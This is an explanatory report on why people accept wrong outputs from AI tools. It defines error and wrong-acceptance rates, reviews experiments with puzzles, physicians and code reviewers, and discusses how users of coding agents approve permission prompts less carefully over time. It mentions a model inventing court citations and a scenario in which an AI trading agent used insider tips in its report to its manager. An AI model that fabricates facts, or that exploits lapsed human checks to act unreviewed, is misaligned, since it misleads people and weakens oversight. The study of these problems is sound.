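# Over-reliance, accepted errors and widening error gaps between user groups in deployed AI products

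## What is an accepted-wrong outcome?

An accepted-wrong outcome occurs when an AI tool produces a wrong output and the user accepts it. For example, a chatbot gives the wrong drug dose and a reader follows it, or a valuation model overprices a house and the tax office issues a bill based on that price. Errors that users notice and discard mostly waste time, but accepted errors enter medical charts, court filings, tax rolls and software, where the next person may not know that a model produced them. Accepting wrong AI output is usually called over-reliance, and rejecting correct output is called under-reliance.

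Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to repair a function that calculates invoice due dates. The assistant proposes a change that reads well and passes the existing tests, so the developer merges it into the product's shared code. The new function miscounts the days in a leap year, and no test covers leap years. The error has no effect until the following February, when some customers receive reminders a day early.

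Approval often involves little checking. Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with some independence, submit their work as pull requests, which are sets of edits that a project can merge or reject. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the repairs that follow such requests, cites an earlier count in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a program that scans for known kinds of fault to compare code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. Most of the new issues were structural weaknesses that make code harder to maintain. Outright bugs were less frequent but often severe, and a successful merge was a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards. The scanner flags suspicious patterns rather than actual failures, so its counts are not an error rate, but they do show that approved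 code can still be incorrect.

### Four cells and three rates

Every output is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts it or does not. That gives four cells:

| | User accepts | User rejects or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Output wrong** | Accepted-wrong outcome (over-reliance) | Caught error |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes over-reliance from under-reliance in the same way. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) defines over-reliance as occurring when users "start accepting incorrect AI outputs". Some definitions are wider, such as the one in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which includes giving a system a task it should not have been given. The table excludes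 that kind of delegation because it may not produce a single output that can be marked right or wrong.

What counts as accepting an output depends on the product. A developer accepts a suggestion by merging it, a chatbot user accepts an answer by acting on it, and a clinician accepts a risk score by treating the patient accordingly. Silence can also be an output. If a clinical model raises no alarm about a deteriorating patient and the ward staff take that as reassurance, the case belongs in the lower left cell.

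Deciding whether an output is wrong requires a standard from outside the tool. An adjudicated label provides one by recording whether the output was right, as judged by a reviewer or shown by a later outcome. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses a practical test that defines a defect as whatever the task's owner would send back. This works for a wrong figure or a failing function, but less well for a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models' output is often partly correct or a matter of opinion.

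Three rates follow from the table.

- The error rate, *e*, is the share of all outputs that are wrong.
- The wrong-acceptance rate, *w*, is the share of wrong outputs that users accept. The catch rate is the rest, 1 − *w*.
- The accepted-wrong rate, *r*, is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted.

They obey a simple identity:

*r* = *e* × *w*

The formula *r* = *e* × *w* makes no assumptions about user behaviour. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and users accept 40 of those 100, then the error rate (*e*) is 10%, the share of wrong outputs that users accept (*w*) is 40%, and the rate of accepted-wrong outcomes (*r*) is 40 in 1,000, or 4.0%. Lijo calculates the rate of "escaped defects" the same way, multiplying a draft's error rate by the chance that the person checking the draft misses the error.

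The tool does not cause every accepted error, since the user might have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis describe newer measures that separate errors the tool caused from those the user would have made anyway, by recording what people decide before they see the advice. A live product seldom records that first decision, so *r* counts all accepted wrong outputs, whether or not the user would have made the same mistake without the tool.

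### A better tool, more accepted errors

Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate of the developer's assistant from 10% to 6%. Because users see fewer mistakes, they check less closely, and their wrong-acceptance rate rises from 40% to 80%. The accepted-wrong rate then rises from 10% × 40% = 4.0% to 6% × 80% = 4.8%. For the same number of outputs, users accept 20% more errors even though the assistant makes 40% fewer.

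The table below fills in the other cells, on the added assumption that users accept 90% of right outputs throughout.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Before the upgrade | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong and accepted | 40 | 48 |
| Wrong and caught | 60 | 12 |
| Right and accepted | 810 | 846 |
| Right and rejected | 90 | 94 |
| All accepted | 850 | 894 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the benefit of a lower *e* has a limit, which can be calculated in advance. If errors fall from 10% to 6%, the gain is gone once *w* rises from 40% to 66.7%. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams, warns that rare mistakes might be harder to detect, which could cause such a rise.

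The same rates apply within a single group of users, such as beginners or people who write in a particular language. For a group *g*, *e*<sub>g</sub> is the share of that group's outputs that are wrong, *w*<sub>g</sub> is the share of those wrong outputs that the group accepts, and *r*<sub>g</sub> = *e*<sub>g</sub> × *w*<sub>g</sub>. A group gap is the difference between two groups in any one of these. Here are two groups of equal size, again with invented figures:

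| | Group A (*e*, *w*, *r*) | Group B (*e*, *w*, *r*) | Both together (*e*, *w*, *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 5%, 40%, 2.0% | 10%, 60%, 6.0% | 7.5%, 53.3%, 4.0% |
| Six months later | 5%, 20%, 1.0% | 10%, 70%, 7.0% | 7.5%, 53.3%, 4.0% |

At release, group B receives twice as many errors as group A and accepts one and a half times as large a share of them, so its accepted-wrong rate is three times as high. Six months later it is seven times as high. Nothing in the combined figures has moved. (The combined *w* is 53.3% and not the plain average of 50% because group B supplies two-thirds of the wrong outputs.)

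A team therefore has to track errors, the acceptance of errors, and the gaps between groups over time. Errors can fall while accepted errors rise, and both errors and their acceptance can stay flat overall while one group's position gets worse. Drift is a change in a tool's performance after release, and it appears in *e*. A change in *w* can come from the users alone, even if the model hasn't changed. Fairness drift is a change in the gap between groups after release, and it can start with either the model or the users. Retraining the model would not help group B in the table, because its error rate never changed.

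### What the usual dashboard counts

The closest figure to these rates on the dashboards that companies provide with their coding assistants is the acceptance rate, the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that users accept. GitHub reports it for its assistant, Copilot, along with the number of active users, lines of code, merged pull requests and the time to merge. In its documentation, GitHub presents a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions as a sign that they are relevant and useful, and tells managers that "a rising rate suggests increasing trust and usefulness". Anthropic offers similar metrics for Claude Code, its coding agent. Its count of accepted lines leaves out later deletions, so a line that a developer accepts and then removes because it broke something still counts as accepted. Neither company lists a measure of how many outputs were wrong.

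In the upgrade example, the acceptance rate rises from 85.0% to 89.4%. The rise combines more right answers from the tool with more accepted errors, and the total doesn't separate the two, so GitHub's reading of the rise as good news is only partly right. Raees and Papangelis make this objection to the agreement rates that many experiments report, which measure how often people follow the advice but not whether they should have.

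Counts of complaints and corrections also mislead, because users can report only the errors they notice. In the example, caught errors fall from 60 to 12 per 1,000 outputs, so a team that counted corrections would see what looks like an 80% improvement.

Counting rejections can't replace counting errors either. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study of rejected agent pull requests in which only 35.7% reflected a clear failure by the agent. These omissions occur because software can easily record a click on "accept", whereas measuring *e* or *w* requires someone to find out whether the output was right.

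### Cockpits and control rooms

The idea of over-reliance predates current AI tools and comes from research on automation in industry and transport. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined the tasks left to the operator of an automated process. The operator monitors whether the system is working correctly and, when it is not, calls a more experienced colleague or takes over. Taking over requires skill in controlling the process and diagnosing faults. Bainbridge complained that designers could leave people with an arbitrary collection of such tasks and give little thought to supporting them.

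Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and attributed much disuse to false alarms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

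Lee and See also distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, arguing that one does not fully determine the other. An experiment by Skitka, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows why this matters for measurement. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was right 94% of the time. The students who had it knew that it could err and that their gauges could not, and they guessed that it was right only about 82% of the time. They would have seemed somewhat sceptical in a survey of trust, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions.

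Even with the accepted errors, the aid was worth having. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100 overall, compared with 84 for students without it.

Because of chatbots, the problem now also affects people who never trained as operators. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up.

### When not checking is reasonable

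A sensible person would accept some errors. Checking takes time, and if errors are rare enough, it takes more time than it saves. Lijo calculates how rare they must be. Suppose that an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. If there is an error, the first minute of checking has a one-in-five chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes only if the error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. Below that, the best policy is not to check, and *w* is 100%.

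Above the line, the user in this model checks until the chance that an undetected error remains falls to 0.85%, then stops. When *e* is 10%, checking takes about 12 minutes and misses 8.5% of errors. When *e* falls to 6%, it takes about 10 minutes and misses 14%. So *w* rises even though the user has not become careless. Because *r* stays at 0.85%, the better tool saves this user time but does not reduce errors in the finished work.

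A rise in *w* alone is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and a rise in *r* is stronger evidence. The upgrade example fits the model closely. A user whose line lies at 4% misses 40% of errors when *e* is 10%, as in the example. If the user knew that the upgrade had cut *e* to 6%, they would miss 66.7% of errors and *r* would stay at 4.0%. If they believed that *e* had fallen to 5%, they would miss 80% and *r* would rise to 4.8%, so the misjudgement of one percentage point accounts for the whole increase in *r*.

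The neat results depend on the model's assumptions about searching, and under other assumptions *r* changes somewhat as the tool improves. Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked briefs of nine figures each, and when its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. To justify skipping the check, a user also has to know *e*, which is hard in practice. Being 95% confident that *e* is below 0.85% requires checking 352 drafts in a row and finding no errors.

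Even a well-informed user may check less than an employer would want. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who skims an AI-written change as weighing effort against benefit, and a shallow review as rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this mathematically, with a worker who bears the effort of checking and an institution that has its own losses when the work is wrong. In the paper's illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort. The worker can then delegate a task that the institution would have preferred done by hand, or stop checking too soon, without any bias or false belief about the tool.

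Their model is also relevant to the gaps between groups. Its workers differ in how well they can spot an AI's errors, and at certain points a very small difference in that skill leads one worker to check carefully and another not to check at all. The same tool then improves the first worker's output and worsens the second's. The model is theoretical and its parameters were chosen for illustration, but Microsoft's framework lists similar differences among real users that raise the risk of over-reliance: limited knowledge of AI, limited expertise in the subject and limited familiarity with the task.

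## How often do people accept wrong answers from AI?

In recent experiments, people accepted between about 13% and about 80% of the wrong answers an AI tool gave them. The low figure comes from a task in which people could see the evidence for themselves, and the high one from puzzles in which checking an answer meant solving the problem again. Researchers usually plant the errors, which lets them count how many of the wrong answers people accept. But planting errors also fixes the error rate, *e*, so these experiments can estimate the wrong-acceptance rate, *w*, but not how many wrong answers people accept from a real product.

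### Following a faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of a kind that invites a quick, wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat window to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

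People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time when it was wrong and 92.7% of the time when it was right. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chat solved 71.0% when the model was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly.

For every 100 puzzles on which the model was set to be wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and adopted its answer on about 42. They solved about 14 fewer puzzles than people working alone, who also got more than half of them wrong. By that estimate, roughly a third of the accepted errors replaced an answer that would have been right, and people would have got the other puzzles wrong even without the model.

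Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their measure is broader than that definition. It counts every wrong answer that a person followed after opening the chat, even if the person had already worked through the puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then seen the model give the same answer. The data therefore show what people did more clearly than how much they thought about it.

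Access to the model also raised people's confidence, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall measurably among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle hardly changed *w*, which was 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it. Money and feedback together had a larger effect in the third experiment, where some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They accepted 57.7% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 80.0% in the control group. They still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the model was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% of those they had to do without it. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which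 helped.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Users who don't know an answer can avoid giving a wrong one by declining to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (July 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Language models tend to invent such details because little text online mentions them. The first experiment used a live model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong, and the later ones used answers recorded from it. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

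In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as a search engine might, and half of the participants also gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the table, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

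| | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Correct answers fell from 27% to 7% with AI, so besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI must have led some people to give up an answer they would otherwise have got right. People were also more confident with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

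Financial stakes helped somewhat. When people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, those with money at stake asked for it less often. In one experiment, they asked on an average of 4.5 out of six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to make people decline to answer if they had access to AI, but they found no sign of this. Where money did make people decline more often, the increase was small and about the same with AI as without.

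Under these payments, it makes sense to give any answer that seems more likely right than wrong. Participants who accepted the AI's answers may therefore have been acting sensibly on a false belief about its error rate, like the misinformed user in the upgrade example.

The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, so the 92% does not estimate how often chatbot users end up with wrong answers. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered the same questions correctly, although every newer model tested failed on the hardest one. The 92% is also not exactly *w*, because some of the wrong answers may have come from the participants rather than the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

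### A steady average with fewer corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) used mistakes that models made without prompting from the researchers. In the study, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions resembling the work of overseeing an AI, such as deciding whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

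Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, each with a short argument for it. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from defaulting to its top answer. In the remaining condition, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in its high-confidence answers, which raters could edit.

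Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% for people working alone to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and on those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The next table converts the published percentages into rounded counts.

| Per 1,000 questions | Questions | Correct alone | Correct with help |
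|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| **All, candidate answers** | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |
| Gemini wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 |
| Gemini right | 634 | 493 | 565 |
| **All, smaller questions** | 1,000 | 625 | 645 |

With the candidate answers, people corrected 56 fewer of the model's mistakes but got 48 more questions right where the model was already correct, which lowered the average by 8. With the smaller questions, they made 52 fewer corrections but got 72 more of the other questions right, so the average rose. If a person's job is to catch the model's errors, these gains matter little, because the model already had those questions right. The losses included safety judgements. On detailed but unsafe household plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one form of help and to 84.9% with the other.

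Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies on Prolific, a recruitment site, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also sorted the questions by the answer each model gave on its own, which was not always the advice raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not. We would expect a fall like the one from 36.7% to 20.6% if help made people repeat more of the model's mistakes, but for these reasons it does not measure *w*.

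The results also varied widely by task. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions.

### Doctors and wrong advice

People trained to use AI can still accept its wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

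Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These percentages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct leading diagnoses was about twice as large in the cases with flawed advice, or 29 percentage points. Every doctor had access to AI advice and had received the training, so the trial does not show how either group would have done without the advice or without the training.

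In a later trial, a simple warning reduced such a loss. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which again contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

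Doctors also follow wrong advice that comes without a written argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram on a standard scale of suspicion, and the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the last 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

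The results were less stark in a study where the errors were the model's own. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded clinicians' diagnoses before they saw the model's answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they switched to the model's answer in 395 of those. The switch led to a correct diagnosis in 379 cases and a wrong one in 16. In another 33 cases, they rejected the model's answer and were right. When clinicians initially disagreed with the model, *w*, the share of wrong answers they accepted, was therefore at most 16 in 49, or 33%. This figure excludes cases where the clinician and the model started with the same wrong diagnosis, so the model's answer gave the clinician no reason to reconsider. Switching also did far more good than harm in this study, which *w* does not measure.

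### Why people accept wrong answers

People's beliefs about an AI tool's reliability affect how many of its errors they accept. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether images contained more dark or light cells, with advice from an AI that erred on one kind of image. In the first phase, people who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy made errors on 29% of the images where the AI erred, compared with 20% for people told it was 80% correct and 13% for people told it was 20% wrong. The last two descriptions are equivalent, so the difference between those two groups comes from the wording.

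The effort of checking is harder to separate from other causes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The film questions fit this explanation, since people with money at stake relied on the AI less. But the time limit in Shaw and Nave's second experiment made checking harder and left *w* almost unchanged. Spending longer on a question doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, three raters who worked through Gemini's smaller questions took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for people working alone, and all three chose the wrong answer. Gemini had filled in each step, and every step supported its own answer.

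Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The film experiments show that an available answer changes what people do, but they do not isolate anchoring as the reason. Marcoccia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people's behavior changes because they trust the AI, because an answer on the screen makes committing feel easier, or because fluent text suppresses doubts that would make them pause. Work by Jain and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues cite, suggests that seeing the AI's conclusion plays a role. Raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion.

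AI explanations can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues asked people whether an AI trading agent's report to its manager was deceptive. The agent had bought shares after receiving insider tips, and it mentioned the tips in the report. The dataset's answer was "not deceptive", and all three people who worked alone chose it. All three people who read Sonnet's arguments for each side chose "deceptive", though they were less confident on average than those who worked alone. Shi and colleagues write that they deferred despite their doubts.

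In that dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one, even though they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred. The better-written argument may have persuaded them, or the question may have misled both them and the model. The study did not show raters the candidates without arguments, which would have separated these two causes. An explanation may help more if it points to something the user can look at. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports this for people reading chest X-rays with an AI that was wrong on a quarter of the images.

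Fluent prose is perhaps the most popular explanation for why people accept wrong answers from AI, and the least tested. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed had not examined directly. To test it, a study would need to present the same wrong answer in both polished and clumsy wording, which neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues did. Fluency is not necessary for the effect, since the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed AI suggestions that were just a category on a scale.

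People can also recognise that an AI's answer is wrong and still act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists rated breast images alongside AI estimates of cancer risk, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to match the estimate. Better skill at spotting errors would not have prevented these changes, because the trainees had already read the images correctly.

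### From the laboratory to daily use

Some features of these experiments probably make *w* higher than it would be in practice. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people find tempting, and the film questions paid a base fee of 30 pence, which gave participants little reason to look up the answers. A doctor with a real patient can order a test or ask a colleague, and has far more reason to do so.

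Other features of these experiments may make *w* lower than it is in everyday use. The AI was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's puzzles and in half the cases in the flawed arm of the first doctors' trial. Few people would keep using a product that failed so often. If people check less when errors are rarer, as in Lijo's model, a more accurate tool could have a higher *w* than these experiments found. Participants also knew that researchers would examine their answers, whereas most of the coding agents' pull requests in the count cited earlier had no record of human review.

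Nearly all of the experiments also took place in a single sitting. Shaw and Nave list this as a limitation, since people who use a tool every day get feedback and revise their trust in it. These users may learn where the tool fails, or they may check its answers less over time.

There is little field evidence on this question. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared doctors' notes for patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes for patients who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as compelling evidence that doctors had not copied the chatbot's content. The result suggests that doctors did not copy wholesale, but it is little evidence of how often they accepted wrong answers. The researchers compared the notes as a whole and did not identify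 the chatbot's errors, so they could easily have missed a few wrong statements that doctors accepted.

The laboratory results are therefore better evidence about what raises or lowers *w*, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, than about its level in any given product. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, people would accept about 2.6 errors per 1,000 outputs at a *w* of 13%, and 16 at a *w* of 80%. A team that took *w* from the published experiments could misestimate the number of accepted errors in its own product by a factor of six.

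## Does checking weaken the longer people use a tool?

As people gain experience with an AI tool, they usually approve more of its output and look at each item less closely. It is hard to tell whether this is a mistake, because users who have learned that the tool is reliable and users who have stopped paying attention both click "approve" more often, and most product data include only the click.

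### One dangerous command in a long session

A coding agent can display a permission prompt and wait for an answer before it runs a command on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how carefully people read these prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

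Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, so the wrong-acceptance rate, *w*, was 86.4%, above the range in the experiments described earlier. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The catch rate fell by more than two-thirds, but this has a modest effect on the number of accepted errors because testers already accept most dangerous commands early in a session. The share they accept, *w*, rises from 83% to 95%, so if dangerous commands are equally common throughout, testers accept about 14% more of them late in a session than early on.

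Anthropic published these results to support a product change, and a low score for human reviewers helps to justify it. New sessions on most of its plans now start in "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most permission prompts. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval could not have harmed anything they cared about. People working on their own files might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

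Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, which further weakens the evidence for a decline within a session. If it did not, the testers who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts, and the 5% figure would partly reflect haste rather than fatigue.

### Approvals in daily use

In live use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence for Anthropic's interpretation that many users click through by reflex, because when dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate barely depends on whether users notice them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only that command approves 99.9% of prompts, and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. Real users refuse about 30 commands in 1,000, so in this example they must refuse most of them for some reason other than danger.

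Standing permissions are better evidence because they remove the check. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Few of the rules were narrow. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed something nearly as broad, such as any Python program, which can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts.

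Some of these users may have good reasons, since a developer who runs the agent in an isolated copy of a project risks little by letting it work alone. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the survey respondents, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, but 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, since people were reporting on themselves.

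### Where people still look

The same Claude Code users who refuse only 3% of commands reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they do not approve everything by reflex. This difference does not show that users catch a larger share of bad plans than of bad commands. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and users may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one.

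Similarly, developers seem to review code more closely than commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. This is risky because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reads. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't guarantee caution, although heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

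The most encouraging evidence comes from an earlier study of the same product, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

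Anthropic raises three other possible explanations for these numbers. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Everyone started with manual approval because it was the default, so some of the change may be people adjusting their settings to suit themselves. Some of the difference may also be between heavy and light users. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared five months later had averaged about five a day.

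Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study also cannot show how many of the agent's mistakes went uninterrupted, a number needed to calculate *w*.

Watching an agent and interrupting it also works only if the user can undo what the agent has already done. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API appear irreversible, and those need to be checked before the agent takes them.

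### Earned trust or lapsed attention?

A user has good reason to check less if the tool's error rate, *e*, has fallen, or if the user has learned from experience that it was lower than they first thought. If they check less without such evidence, their attention has lapsed. The distinction matters because forcing a user with well-founded trust to check more would waste their time.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 code reviews by 400 reviewers, each of whom had assessed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

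Yu and colleagues favour lapsed attention as the explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it as thoroughly as before. This argument is doubtful because, in Lijo's model, even a well-informed user checks less when errors become rarer. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on.

Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with each reviewer's experience but hardly changed with the date. If the agents' improvement over the year had caused the rise, the date should have mattered more. But reviewers might also learn to give agents clearer instructions as they gain experience, and so receive better code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, so the study cannot rule out that the reviewers' growing trust was earned.

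The most direct way to decide is to measure *e* over the same period. Anthropic's autonomy study comes close to doing this for its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That looks like earned trust, although Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

The seriousness of missed errors also helps show whether users had good reason to relax. A user who did should still catch a command that would wipe a disk, even if they let a badly named variable through. The testers did poorly by this standard, since the planted command was clearly dangerous. They also had little evidence that the prompts were safe. After fifty harmless prompts in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of dangerous prompts is still 5.8%.

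Time away from the tool would also help show why people check less. A night's sleep should restore a tired person's attention but not change their belief about the tool's reliability. If a tester's catch rate fell from 17% to 5% in one session and returned to 17% the next morning, fatigue would be the more likely cause. A sudden drop in the tool's quality would help distinguish belief from habit, because people who were tracking its reliability should start checking again, while people acting from habit should continue as before.

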